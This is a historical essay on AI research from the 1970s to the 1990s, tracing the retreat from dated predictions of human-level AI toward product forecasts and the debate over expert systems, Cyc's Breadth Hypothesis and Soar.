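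McCarthy refused to adapt. In *Reaction to reaction*, his August 1975 reply to Licklider, he complained that he had become an administrator with no say over which research was most promising. He said that if he could not keep a viable effort in formal reasoning, he would give up ARPA's support "rather than the research area" and limit himself to work on paper. His 1984 lecture on MYCIN shows that he was still working on common sense.

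McCarthy could make that threat because he was already famous and his kind of research needed little equipment. A graduate student who needed a large computer had less choice. The National Research Council notes that most of AI's founders continued to study basic questions, while some of their students and other younger researchers looked for practical problems. This fits the view that funding changed the field more by determining which new projects could start than by changing its leaders' minds.

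## How dated predictions of general intelligence gave way to product forecasts

Most of AI's founders kept studying basic questions through the funding changes of the 1970s, but they became much less willing to predict when machines would match people. In the summer of 1973, Allen Hammond wrote in the journal Science that the field had outlived the "excess optimism" of its early years, although outsiders still judged it by its promises from those years. The SIGART Newsletter (1973), which the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group sent to its members, reprinted the article.

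Researchers kept making forecasts, but they began to predict when particular products would appear. Some of the best known among them gave either a very wide range of years for human-level AI or no date at all.

### A poll of 67 computer scientists

In a 1972 poll on the future of machine intelligence, 67 British and American computer scientists were asked how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Michie published their answers as a graph in February 1973, and Muehlhauser gives them as percentages.

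| Expected wait | Implied date | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

No such system existed by 1992, so the most optimistic quarter were wrong, as Simon's forecast for 1980 had been. Most respondents expected human-level AI within 50 years, but nearly three-quarters thought it would take more than 20. This supports the suspicion that the published forecasts of the 1960s came from the field's optimists. Muehlhauser knows of no earlier survey on the question, so the results do not show that opinion had become more cautious.

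They also estimated when AI would bring significant benefits to industry and when it would contribute to the study of the brain. Most thought that achieving the field's goals would enrich people's intellectual and cultural lives. Asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Those who saw a substantial risk presumably took the prospect of such machines seriously.

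Michie did not explain who chose the poll's 67 respondents, how many other people declined to answer, or how many of the 67 worked in machine intelligence rather than in a field close to it. According to *Michie Survey*, a summary by the research project AI Impacts, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. The respondents apparently did not say how confident they were, so the results give guesses and firm convictions equal weight.

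Even the percentages are uncertain. They add up to 101 because of rounding, and 67 answers cannot produce 32%, since 21 people make 31% and 22 make 33%. Some people may have skipped the question. Sixty answers, divided 16, 19 and 25, would produce exactly these figures, but rounding in a more detailed breakdown could also explain them. Unlike Muehlhauser, AI Impacts reports that almost all the respondents expected to wait more than 20 years. The two probably disagree about people who answered "20 years", because AI Impacts also describes the group as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50.

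Michie did not put much weight on the poll. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and that he could only record samples of opinion. He was more willing to commit himself on a smaller target, a "working model" of an intelligent system that would meet seven requirements:

- form its own internal picture of its surroundings
- use that picture to make plans
- look around as it acted, to decide which part of a plan to follow
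- recover when a plan failed
- cope with complicated and disorderly surroundings
- accept new goals and work out how to reach them
- learn from its past successes and failures

Experimental programs could already do each of these things separately, though researchers understood learning least. Michie thought that complete but very primitive working models were "not very far off". He left for "separate consideration" how much longer it would take to bring them near human level.

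Michie's article came closest to giving a schedule when it discussed a vehicle for exploring Mars. Michie pointed out that the computer that guided Apollo to the Moon and back did not need to plan, because its programmers had written a routine for every probable situation. A robot sent out to the tobacconist would have a harder job, since the stairs might be blocked, the front door locked or the weather wet. A Mars vehicle would face similar surprises on unknown ground, so planners thought it would first need a specific ten-year programme of machine intelligence research.

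### Dates for products

In October 1972, the SIGART Newsletter (1972) announced a forecasting project for the coming year, in which the San Francisco Bay Area chapters of three societies would send out a questionnaire about the chances of "specific technical achievements" in AI and their consequences for society. The plan probably led to a study presented at the field's international conference the next summer. Stephen Coles, the newsletter's editor, co-wrote it with three others.

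In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) divided AI into areas and imagined products that might result from progress in each. They then ran a Delphi study, a polling method invented by the RAND Corporation in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. The experts predicted when each product would have a prototype and when it would reach the market. They also judged whether each product's uses were possible and desirable.

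A prototype has to work only once for the people who built it, but a commercial product also needs customers, affordable computers and someone to maintain it. Two medical programs later illustrated this difference, as PUFF entered routine use and MYCIN never did. A single predicted date for "medical diagnosis by computer" would not have distinguished a working prototype from a commercial product.

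Product forecasts are easier to check than predictions of general intelligence. If experts expect a certain kind of commercial system by a certain year, anyone can look for it when that year comes. It is much harder to agree on whether a machine has reached the intelligence of an adult human. Product forecasts can be just as wrong, but they are more useful to a sponsor or company deciding what to pay for.

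Firschein and colleagues wrote that machines were "still remote" from intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. They also printed a table on when that might change, which appears to show the 1972 poll's results, but in their own study they asked the experts about products. They did so more than a year before Heilmeier took over ARPA, so his demands for milestones cannot explain the choice. Practical questions were already prominent at the conference, which devoted three sessions to AI's funding, applications and impact, according to *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973).

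In July 1974, the same four researchers published "Intelligent machines are on the way" in IEEE Spectrum (1974), a magazine for electrical engineers. Although the title sounds like a 1960s headline, the article reviewed applications in control, identification, diagnosis, teaching and games (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1974). The magazine's editors had not entirely given up the grander idea of Good's "ultraintelligent machine", and advertised the article with a line about "automatic thinkers" that might control the future.

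### Five to 500 years

Good himself stopped naming a year and tied his forecast to chess. The SIGART Newsletter reported in 1972 that he expected an ultraintelligent machine within five years of the first program that could defeat the world champion. The best program was then rated about 1500, and Bobby Fischer 2824. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997, but no ultraintelligent machine had appeared by 2002, so the forecast failed. Deep Blue won mainly through very fast search rather than the abstraction, generalization and learning that master-level chess had seemed to require.

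McCarthy gave no usable date. In April 1972, he wrote to Michie about a meeting that June at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, where a working party would discuss the future of intelligent machines. McCarthy thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, but wrote that this might take five years or five hundred. He thought researchers still had to make some fundamental discoveries and most likely had not identified the fundamental problems. The work might need a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's.

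He also doubted that the meeting would be useful and warned that the participants might waste each other's time. In Michie's account, the working party spent much of its time on more foreseeable systems, such as computer networks that would run a city's telephones, traffic and banks. It worried that city dwellers might come to depend on systems nobody fully understood.

McCarthy's letter is five years older than the earliest version of the line that Muehlhauser could find. In a 1977 article, McCarthy said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he believed it would take "five to 500 years". The Manhattan Project was a huge engineering effort that built the first atomic bombs using physics that scientists already largely understood. McCarthy thought AI still lacked the equivalent of that physics.

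By 1981, Minsky was quoting McCarthy's estimate as "four to 400 years". Minsky later remembered holding this vague view at the time of the Life article. The 1972 letter makes his memory a little more plausible, because it shows that the idea was already circulating among his colleagues, but it is not evidence of what Minsky himself thought.

McCarthy's range of five to 500 years implied that human-level AI was possible and could come soon. He attributed the uncertainty to missing discoveries rather than a shortage of money or computers. But the far end of the range is 100 times the near end, and he did not say how likely any part of it was.

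Two people could accept the range of 5 to 500 years and still disagree about almost everything a planner would want to know. One might think human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in any year of that range. The other might think its chance of arriving is the same for each doubling of the wait, so that 5 to 10 years is as likely as 50 to 100.

| View | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
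| Every year equally likely | 3% chance | 9% chance |
| Every doubling of the wait equally likely | 30% chance | 50% chance |
| Respondents to the 1972 poll | 27% of answers | 59% of answers |

The last row is only a rough comparison, because the share of people who expect something is not the same as one person's estimate of its probability. McCarthy's words could mean that he thought each doubling of the wait was equally likely, which would make him about as optimistic as the computer scientists in the poll, or that he thought every year was equally likely, which would make him far more pessimistic.

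In 1972, the range of five to 500 years ran from 1977 to 2472. McCarthy repeated it in 1977, after five years without the necessary discoveries, which moved the dates to 1982 and 2477. Only success before 1977 or failure until 2472 could have proved the original version wrong. Simon's prediction for 1980, by contrast, could be checked that year, and it was wrong.

Such a range may still have been the most honest answer. If progress depends on an idea nobody has had yet, the speed of past work is a poor guide to when the idea will come. McCarthy could have named a single year, which would have been easier to check but would have implied knowledge he did not have.

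### Which goals could have a schedule

McCarthy explained his refusal to give a date more fully in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (May 1973), a memo he wrote with ARPA's support for the field in mind. He said that machines would eventually be able to do any intellectual task people can do, faster and more reliably. The evidence for this had not changed much in twenty years. But nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a development programme that would probably produce it "in a specific time". He thought the problem was about as hard as writing the DNA for an artificial animal with chosen features.

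McCarthy applied the same test to computer vision. He judged that nobody could promise the success of a programme to match human or primate sight. Useful vision systems for factories, cars and the military could probably be developed, because they needed much less than human ability, and he thought some might even be worth their cost.

The same researcher could welcome a schedule for a product and reject one for human-level AI because only the product's remaining work was known. A development programme starts from methods that people already understand well enough to list what is left to do, even if they misjudge how long it will take. McCarthy thought no such list existed for human-level AI.

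The important difference was whether the work needed a basic discovery, and a company could easily want to sell a product that did. Domestic robots were one such product, and in 1978 McCarthy reportedly said that they were also "anywhere from five to 500 years away". A robot working in ordinary homes faces much the same disorder as Michie's robot on its way to the tobacconist.

### Three forecasts between 1971 and 1992

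Only three of the 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser examined date from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. McCarthy's "five to 500 years" is not among them, so the count shows how many people gave usable dates rather than how many thought human-level AI was possible.

Moravec and Waltz both arrived at their dates by estimating the computing power of the human brain and working out when machines would reach it if hardware kept improving at the same rate. Researchers who thought that knowledge was the main obstacle had no similar trend to project. They could count the rules in a program, but nobody knew how many rules, or what kind, would give it a person's general ability.

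The collection itself is a poor sample. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, put together the original version. Muehlhauser sorted the forecasts into four groups:

- 5 from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971
- 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s
- 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012
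- 29 others

These numbers add up to 75 instead of 65. The last one is probably a misprint for 19, which would also fit Muehlhauser's statement that the other three groups make up about 70% of the collection. If so, the futurists and Kruel's interviews account for 41 of the 65 forecasts.

MIRI had close links to both groups. One of its founders was among the futurists, and it had created the website that published most of the interviews. Muehlhauser suspected that people from another circle, such as machine learning researchers, might have found quite different forecasts. Much of the collection also relied on secondary sources, which he had often found to disagree with the originals.

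Three is therefore a minimum for the period. Muehlhauser found several forecasts missing from the collection and suspected that more reading would turn up many others. A remark in a newspaper or lecture from 1975 is harder to find than an online interview from 2011, or than Simon's and Minsky's predictions from the 1960s, which writers have repeated for decades. The difference between periods is probably smaller than it appears in the collection.

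It is unlikely to be an illusion, however, because the histories Muehlhauser consulted also gave the impression that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

Muehlhauser also knew of no expert survey on the timing of human-level AI between the 1972 poll and one in 2005. This is weaker evidence about researchers' opinions than the lack of individual forecasts, because researchers can only answer surveys that someone conducts. It may be better evidence of which questions seemed worth asking. The Delphi study shows that, within about a year of the 1972 poll, experts were willing to estimate dates for AI products.

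### A goal without a date

Researchers who stopped giving dates had not necessarily given up the goal of general intelligence. McCarthy restated the goal in the same memo in which he refused to give a date. In 1973, Minsky told Hammond that AI was important as research on theories of intelligence, and that work on robots and computer vision helped this research regardless of its practical uses. In July 1973, McCarthy and Michie took part in a BBC discussion with Lighthill on the subject "The General Purpose Robot is a Mirage". The two sides still disagreed about whether general intelligence made sense as a goal.

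Simon also continued to work on general problem solving. The SIGART Newsletter reported in 1973 that he and the psychologist John R. Hayes had received $56,000 from the National Science Foundation to study how people turn an unfamiliar problem into one they can deal with. They ultimately wanted a program that could read written instructions and work out what the problem was, which a person had to do for the General Problem Solver (GPS). The announcement gave no date for reaching this ambitious goal.

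Feigenbaum stated the field's long-range goal in terms of how people instruct computers. In his 1977 report, he repeated his 1974 description, which arranged computer use along a line from "how" to "what". At the "how" end, the user supplies all the intelligence and tells the machine exactly what to do at every step. Programming languages had already moved users some way toward "what", because a programmer could write a short instruction and the computer would translate it into many smaller ones.

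At the "what" end, users describe what they want, perhaps in English or with pictures. Their descriptions may be vague or contain mistakes. The computer uses its knowledge of the user's world to work out what they mean, fill in gaps, correct errors and find the intermediate steps, then turns the request into instructions it can carry out. Feigenbaum described research near this end of the line as the long-range goal of AI, but he gave no date for reaching it.

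This was still a very ambitious goal, since a computer that could do all this for any request would need much of the common sense that Minsky and McCarthy wanted. But Feigenbaum's version did not mention matching a person, and it allowed progress in small steps. PUFF was already some distance along the line, since the hospital supplied a patient's measurements and the program decided which rules applied. A builder of expert systems could therefore claim to be working towards the long-range goal without predicting human-level AI.

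However, Feigenbaum's line measures how much instruction a program needs, not how many subjects it can handle. A program could come close to the "what" end for breathing tests and still be unable to do anything else.

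## Whether expert systems were a route to general intelligence

PUFF was good at interpreting breathing tests, but building more programs like it would only have covered more specialties. By the 1980s, AI researchers disagreed about whether this work brought general intelligence any closer. McCarthy thought that most of it did not lead in that direction. Many people who built expert systems thought that a useful program needed no further justification. Feigenbaum and a younger researcher, Douglas Lenat, argued that a program would eventually become general if it had enough knowledge, about ordinary life as well as a specialty.

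### What MYCIN's rules could not express

McCarthy lectured on generality when he received the Turing Award in 1971, but he was dissatisfied with the lecture and never published it. *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, the replacement he wrote fifteen years later, reported that the problem was "almost as unsolved as ever". One symptom was that a small addition to the idea behind a program often forced its designers to rewrite the whole program. Another was that nobody knew how to make a database of common-sense facts that any program could consult. It would have to cover what happens when a robot moves an object, what people can be expected to know about their own families, and how buying and selling work.

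McCarthy credited the General Problem Solver as the first program to separate goals and subgoals from any particular subject. He thought it had failed as a general problem solver because most problems do not consist of turning one expression into another. Tools like EMYCIN were general in a similar way, since their users changed the rules and kept the mechanism. But McCarthy thought the rules were too limited to hold general knowledge.

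His example was canned food. Sealing a can keeps new bacteria out and heat kills the bacteria inside, so a person can conclude that heating a sealed can will sterilize it. A program like MYCIN could not draw this conclusion, because it applied its rules only to particular things it could name. It would have had to list the bacteria in the can and establish that each one was dead. The general conclusion requires reasoning about all the bacteria at once, without knowing how many there are.

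A rule also ties a fact to a single use. In his lecture on MYCIN, McCarthy pointed out that someone who knows that colliding objects make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain one they heard. In a rule-based program, the fact exists only as part of a procedure for doing one of these things. McCarthy wanted programs to store facts in logic, independently of their use, and to work out later what to do with them.

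This objection is more serious than MYCIN's mistake about cholera, which one extra rule could have fixed. If McCarthy was right, expert systems could not grow into general intelligence just by adding rules, because their knowledge was in the wrong form.

McCarthy's own approach had not produced a general program either. The theorem provers of 1969 were too slow to use his logical descriptions of actions. General statements also had endless exceptions. Birds can fly, but penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet in concrete cannot. By the late 1970s, researchers had found ways for a program to assume that a bird can fly unless it had information that the bird was unusual. But McCarthy found that he could always think of situations in which his latest axioms failed. He wrote that he might be discouraged from continuing if people who did not use logic were having significant success with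 generality, but he did not think they were.

### Limited goals

McCarthy later wrote in *From Here to Human-Level AI* that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing discoveries had led many researchers to redefine AI. He thought some of their definitions ruled out human-level AI by leaving part of the task to people.

The part McCarthy had in mind was deciding what is relevant. In a bounded situation, someone decides in advance which facts a program should consider, whereas any fact might matter in a common-sense situation. He illustrated the difference with an exam question about how to find a building's height with a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom, but a student might also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height.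 An examiner can judge all these answers even though nobody listed them beforehand.

McCarthy thought almost all experimental work in AI had dealt with bounded situations. MYCIN's builders had recommended choosing bounded problems because expert systems did well on them, but McCarthy thought this choice also kept the programs from becoming general.

In a talk on human-level AI, McCarthy (2004) said that all the early AI researchers had aimed for human-level intelligence, and that AI as an industrial technology "with limited goals" came along in the 1970s. He doubted that much of the research aimed at short-term payoffs was on any path to human-level AI, and added that the researchers did not claim it was. Many people who built expert systems indeed made no such claim, but Lenat and Feigenbaum did.

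Minsky and Schank complained in the 1980s that expert systems relied on old techniques. The complaint was largely fair. McCarthy traced rule-based programs back to Newell and Simon's work in the 1950s, and Feigenbaum readily agreed that MYCIN's way of reasoning was simple. But he did not see this as a weakness, because he thought progress came from new knowledge. If he was right, the age of the reasoning methods did not matter.

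According to Muehlhauser, Nilsson wrote in 1995 that AI had changed its focus during the 1970s partly because building general, intelligent systems was "very hard". In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nilsson also claimed that another shift was beginning, back towards building programs with general, humanlike competence. These programs would use specialized ones as tools, as people do. On this view, expert systems would be useful to a general intelligence, but building more of them would not produce one.

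Ten years later, he proposed measuring progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines could perform. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes this "employment test", which requires programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The test returned the emphasis to the full range of human work, but a large collection of narrow programs could score well because no single program had to do every job. Even so, most jobs involve enough unexpected situations that programs like MYCIN would have failed at them.

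### Useful programs as a goal in themselves

Answering questions after his lecture on MYCIN, McCarthy said that programs could do many useful things without common sense, and gave MYCIN and chess programs as examples. A program that writes reports on breathing tests is useful to a hospital whether or not it could also understand a children's story.

Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had helped found a company that sold expert systems, made a broader case for practical work. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that a field ought to be able to demonstrate incremental progress (Hayes-Roth 1997). He acknowledged that this was a value judgment, but thought that many of the field's researchers and supporters shared it. Expert systems met this standard. DEC could count how many orders R1 configured correctly each year, but nobody could say how much closer the field had come to human-level AI in the same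 time.

By the mid-1990s, some researchers went further and rejected the older goal, arguing that trying to make a machine pass for a person, as Alan Turing had proposed in 1950, harmed AI.

Earlier research also supports the case for practical work. Nilsson wrote in his history of AI that until about the early 1970s, most researchers had worked on what Papert called "toy" problems, such as puzzles and games, or in highly controlled laboratory settings. Researchers who turned to medicine or geology were therefore moving from one set of narrow problems to a harder and more useful set, not abandoning programs that had general intelligence.

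Specialized work could also produce methods that others could reuse. EMYCIN was developed from a program about infections, and the statistical methods in the speech program DRAGON remained in use after the project that funded them ended. But Nilsson noted that successful applications encouraged the field to divide into specialties, such as expert systems and natural language processing. A method from one specialty could help with general intelligence only if someone was trying to combine it with methods from the others.

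Hayes-Roth's argument justifies building expert systems whether or not they lead to anything more general, but it gives no reason to think that they do. Lenat and Feigenbaum tried to provide such a reason.

### The Breadth Hypothesis

Lenat had earlier written two programs, AM and Eurisko, to make discoveries of their own. AM started with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. Eurisko ran for several thousand hours of computer time on half a dozen subjects. Both programs' discoveries surprised Lenat, but both programs eventually stopped making progress. He concluded that they had started with too little knowledge to keep learning, though he had expected computing time to be the limit.

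In 1984, Lenat began Cyc, a project to give a computer the everyday knowledge that people share, at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, that US companies had set up to compete with Japan. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) presented the project as a cure for both the brittleness of expert systems and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. They wrote that more elegant remedies, such as machine learning and programs that understood language, had been difficult to scale up because they lacked a large base of real-world knowledge.

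Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) made the full argument two years later in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. The paper began with the knowledge principle, which they thought the success of expert systems had confirmed. Many useful tasks were so narrow that a program needed only 50 to 1,000 rules to become competent, and about as many more to come close to a top expert. But such a program became useless as soon as it went outside its subject.

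People also do worse outside their specialties, but they decline more gradually. A program that knew only about skin diseases might diagnose measles from the reddish spots on a ten-year-old car. An engineer repairing an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, on experience with the manufacturer's other products, or on switching the device off and on and shaking it. The engineer might even remember how a car engine failed. Lenat and Feigenbaum explained this difference with their Breadth Hypothesis, which holds that to deal with unexpected situations, a program must be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant subjects.

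They realized this might look like a retreat to general problem solving, and asked whether they "of all people" were now recommending it. They said yes, but most of a program's power would still come from specialist knowledge. They also thought general intelligence required no sophisticated new way of reasoning. A program could store its reasoning strategies as further knowledge and switch between them as needed.

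Another of their examples shows why nobody could get the same result by connecting existing expert systems. If somebody accidentally drilled a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people would realize that the machine could still cut large parts, but that small ones might fall through the hole. A factory scheduling program would not, because its builders had described only the aspects of the machine that scheduling required. They left out the rest to make the program efficient.

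Every expert system had its own simplified version of time, objects and people's beliefs. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a program connecting many of these systems would need nearly all of ordinary common knowledge. This is a serious problem for the "big switch hypothesis" that Feigenbaum's group had described in 1971, because the switch would need almost as much knowledge of the world as a person has.

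Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore agreed with much of McCarthy's criticism. They called expert systems "just a local maximum", meaning a solution that small changes only make worse, even though a better one exists. They compared the lack of common knowledge to a mattress in the road that every driver steers around and nobody moves. Each researcher could work around the problem and have a narrow program running in six months, so nobody spent ten years solving it. Feigenbaum's agreement is notable because he had done more than almost anyone to promote expert systems.

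Their evidence for the hypothesis came mostly from the failures of other programs. The grammar of "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York" doesn't show who was flying. To work that out, a program needs information about the statue's size and the fact that people travel by air. Similarly, someone who reads that Napoleon died and that Wellington was saddened can work out that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. Researchers could supply the facts needed for any one passage, but the next passage would require more.

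The examples make a good case that a program needs broad knowledge to understand ordinary language, but they do not show that broad knowledge would be enough, or that a program could find the right piece of it when needed. Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that they had less hard evidence for breadth than for the knowledge principle, which is why they called breadth a hypothesis.

### A million frames in ten years

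Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a knowledge base of under a million frames would improve performance significantly. They expected building it to take about ten years, 200 person-years and $50 million. For a million frames, each person would have to enter about 5,000 frames a year, or 20 every working day, at a cost of $50 per frame.

The figure of a million was meant to cover roughly everything that a person knows. They based it on three estimates.

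| Source | Basis of the estimate | Number of frames |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | 30,000 encyclopedia articles, with 30 frames for each | 900,000 |
| Japan's Electronic Dictionary Research project | 200,000 words, with one frame for each in a few languages | 1 million if there are five languages |
| Minsky | Four new long-term memories an hour for the 200,000 hours from birth to age 21 | 800,000 |

The agreement between these estimates, which Lenat and Feigenbaum called independent, is less impressive than it looks because each depends on a guess about how much knowledge goes into one frame. If an article needed 300 frames instead of 30, Cyc's estimate would rise to nine million. Lenat and Feigenbaum also mentioned that counting the connections in the brain gave much larger numbers, but they set these aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories.

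They thought that Cyc might need only 20% to 50% of the million. They reasoned that a speaker expects a listener to recognize most of the concepts in a conversation, and that a listener who often misses several in a row knows too little. They took 30% as a working figure, assuming that useful concepts were spread evenly. But on that assumption, a program with 30% of the concepts would miss any given three in a row about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), which seems to fail their own test. With 50%, it would still miss all three about one time in eight.

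Their plan for the next thirty years had three stages:

1. People would slowly enter a large, broad knowledge base by hand.
2. Once the program knew enough, it would learn faster by reading and by absorbing existing databases.
3. When it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would have to make discoveries by running its own research projects.

They expected the first two stages to take about ten years each and to produce "a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge". That implies a date of about 2007, or 2004 if the count starts with Cyc in 1984. They also wrote of suggestive evidence that the programme could be completed by the end of the century, which does not fit their schedule. They ranked this as the least certain of their claims.

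Lenat and Feigenbaum, who believed that knowledge was the main obstacle, were giving a date for something close to human-level AI. Their forecast is not among the three from 1971 to 1992 in the collection that Muehlhauser examined. They based the date on how much a person knows and how fast a team could type it in, not on the growth of computing power. Their prediction did not cover perception and movement, which they recognized their approach did not suit. They planned only to give Cyc enough information to understand people doing these things.

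### Entering common sense by hand

Lenat's team worked through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence. They entered some of its facts, but were more interested in what the writer assumed readers already knew. For example, a writer might say that a factory uses up coke to turn ore into metal, without explaining that the coke and the ore must each be worth less than the metal. The team entered this unstated fact, then generalized it as far as they could, to the rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than what goes into them.

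They also looked at the gaps between sentences. If a history article described one event and then another, they asked what a reader would assume had happened in between. Finally, they asked which questions anyone should be able to answer after reading the article, and added the knowledge needed to answer them.

The team usually entered a new concept by copying the frame for a similar one and editing it. This saved work and helped different people use the same slots in the same way. If a fact was awkward to express, the team added a new kind of slot.

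Cyc could then combine these facts to draw conclusions that nobody had entered. Lenat and Feigenbaum did not expect all of Cyc's knowledge to be consistent. They pointed out that physics had advanced for decades with incompatible wave and particle models of light. If Cyc found a contradiction, it would back up and try something else.

They had no detailed plan for how Cyc would find the few relevant facts among a million. They proposed to wait until the program was finding useful analogies through very long searches, and then ask what knowledge people use to shorten them. This was a considerable risk. Minsky and Papert had warned in the early 1970s that each new fact gives a program more to search through, and a million entries can form about a trillion ordered pairs.

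McCarthy read a draft in 1987 and thought it would be a substantial contribution, but he raised a related problem. Suppose a program has knowledge about horses and about children's birthday parties, but none that connects them, and somebody suggests bringing a horse to a party to give the children rides. The program has to work out whether the horse is suitable for children of that age, whether the others should watch while each child takes a turn, and what to do about the ones who are afraid. McCarthy thought that combining knowledge in this way required logic or something equivalent.

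He also asked whether the missing common sense could be added to MYCIN or whether its builders would have to start again. He guessed that it needed a new foundation, but that its rules could be moved there more or less intact. If so, the work of collecting expert knowledge would not have been wasted, even if the programs were a dead end. This is a more favourable view of expert systems than his later remarks suggest.

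The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith criticized Cyc's foundations in a 1991 review of a longer version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper. He objected that they had gone straight from broad intuitions to a detailed plan without answering the difficult questions in between, such as what it means for a program to represent something and how its symbols are connected to the world they are supposed to describe. A program can store many facts, as an encyclopedia does, without understanding them.

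Lenat and Feigenbaum had answered this kind of objection in 1987 by arguing that researchers should build systems first. They wrote that AI already had plenty of theories of intelligence, that premature formal theory would only hide nature's surprises, and that the real obstacles would become clear once somebody had built a very large knowledge base. They suspected that many of their colleagues wanted elegant theories out of envy of physics.

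This is a reasonable answer to questions that an experiment can settle, such as whether new facts become easier or harder to enter as the knowledge base grows. It is a weaker answer to Smith, because builders who enlarge a knowledge base will not discover what is missing from its design unless they know what to look for. Lenat and Feigenbaum insisted that a good experiment must be able to prove its designers wrong, but they promised only a "significant" improvement from Cyc and did not say what result would count against the Breadth Hypothesis.

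### Cyc after eleven years

Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reported that the project had taken a person-century of work by November 1995. Cyc contained about 100,000 general concepts and about a million hand-written common-sense axioms, and it had inferred and stored millions more. Lenat's team reported that new facts took less work to enter as the knowledge base grew, which settled one of the questions from 1987 in their favour.

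The project had therefore used about half of the planned labour in slightly more than the planned ten years. The original target was a million frames, each of which can hold many facts about a concept, so Cyc's million axioms do not necessarily meet it. If the 100,000 concepts are the better comparison, Cyc had reached a tenth of the target and half of the 200,000 that Lenat and Feigenbaum had considered the minimum.

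The more important test was whether Cyc could begin to learn mainly by reading, which the plan called for after about ten years. Lenat reported that most of the time had gone into writing down knowledge by hand. He described applications that Cyc had made possible or soon would. A sponsor might hope for these from a large knowledge base, but they were not the acceleration in learning that was supposed to lead to human-level knowledge.

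In 2004 McCarthy asked whether human-level AI could come from adding more axioms "of the same kind" to Cyc, from computers a thousand times faster, or from bigger neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. He answered no to all three because he thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas.

McCarthy's answer about neural networks has held up less well than his answer about Cyc. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, later acquired broad everyday knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that breadth would make programs much less brittle, but wrong that people had to build a large knowledge base by hand before a program could learn effectively from text. They had dismissed the hope that a big enough neural network might suffice. Large language models also relied on new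 network designs and training methods, so McCarthy was at least partly right about the need for new ideas.

### One reasoning mechanism for every task

Research on general intelligence continued throughout the expert-systems boom, and Newell was one of its leaders. In 1980, he proposed that researchers could describe an intelligent system at what he called the knowledge level, by stating its goals and knowledge and assuming that it will choose actions it knows will help it reach those goals. If someone wants milk and knows that the shop closes at five, we can predict that they will go before then. The prediction is the same whether the knowledge is stored in rules, frames or a brain.

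The idea helped to separate the question of what a program needs to know from the question of what mechanism can store and use that knowledge. Arguments about expert systems often mixed the two. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the second question was largely solved. Newell disagreed, and spent much of the 1980s working on it with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom.

Soar is an architecture with one fixed reasoning mechanism for all tasks. It treats every task as a search for a series of operators that leads from the present state to a goal, and it uses rules to suggest operators and choose between them. If the rules do not settle the choice, Soar makes settling it a subgoal and works on that in the same way. It then stores the result as a new rule so that it does not need to repeat the search.

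Soar can choose each step directly, much as an expert system does, if it has enough rules for a task, but with few rules it has to search as GPS did. Its developers tested this by having it do part of R1's job of configuring computers. It was slow with general methods and much faster when they gave it specialist knowledge. In Soar, the choice between general reasoning and knowledge, which Minsky and Papert had called a caricature, depended on how much knowledge the program had.

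In 1986 McCarthy described Soar as Newell's latest candidate for a general way to represent problems. Soar's states did not have to be expressions, so it avoided one of the faults McCarthy saw in GPS. But it had no stock of common knowledge like Cyc's. For each new kind of task, somebody still had to supply the states, the operators and at least a few rules, much the same work GPS had required in 1959.

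## Whether the shift made researchers reluctant to forecast general AI

Lenat and Feigenbaum's schedule for Cyc was unusual for the 1980s. Expert systems had brought money and confidence back to AI, but few researchers resumed predicting when machines would match people. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mostly about narrow programs that companies could sell. For example, a 1982 Fortune article opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough in genuine machine intelligence, but was mostly about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Daniel Crevier, who later wrote a history of AI, remembered thinking that broad AI might still be many years away, while programs that captured an expert's decisions seemed to be coming soon.

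Researchers did not resume giving dates for human-level AI when funding returned, so a shortage of money cannot fully explain why they stopped. It is also hard to tell reluctance from honest doubt in the published record. A researcher may give no date out of reluctance, fearing that a wrong prediction could damage a career, or out of doubt, because human-level AI seems very distant or there is no good way to estimate when it will arrive.

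### Dates based on computing power

Moravec and Waltz both started their forecasts from hardware. In the early 1970s, Moravec was a student at Stanford, working on computer vision. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that it quickly became obvious the laboratory's computer was far too slow for even basic vision in real time. His adviser, McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough.

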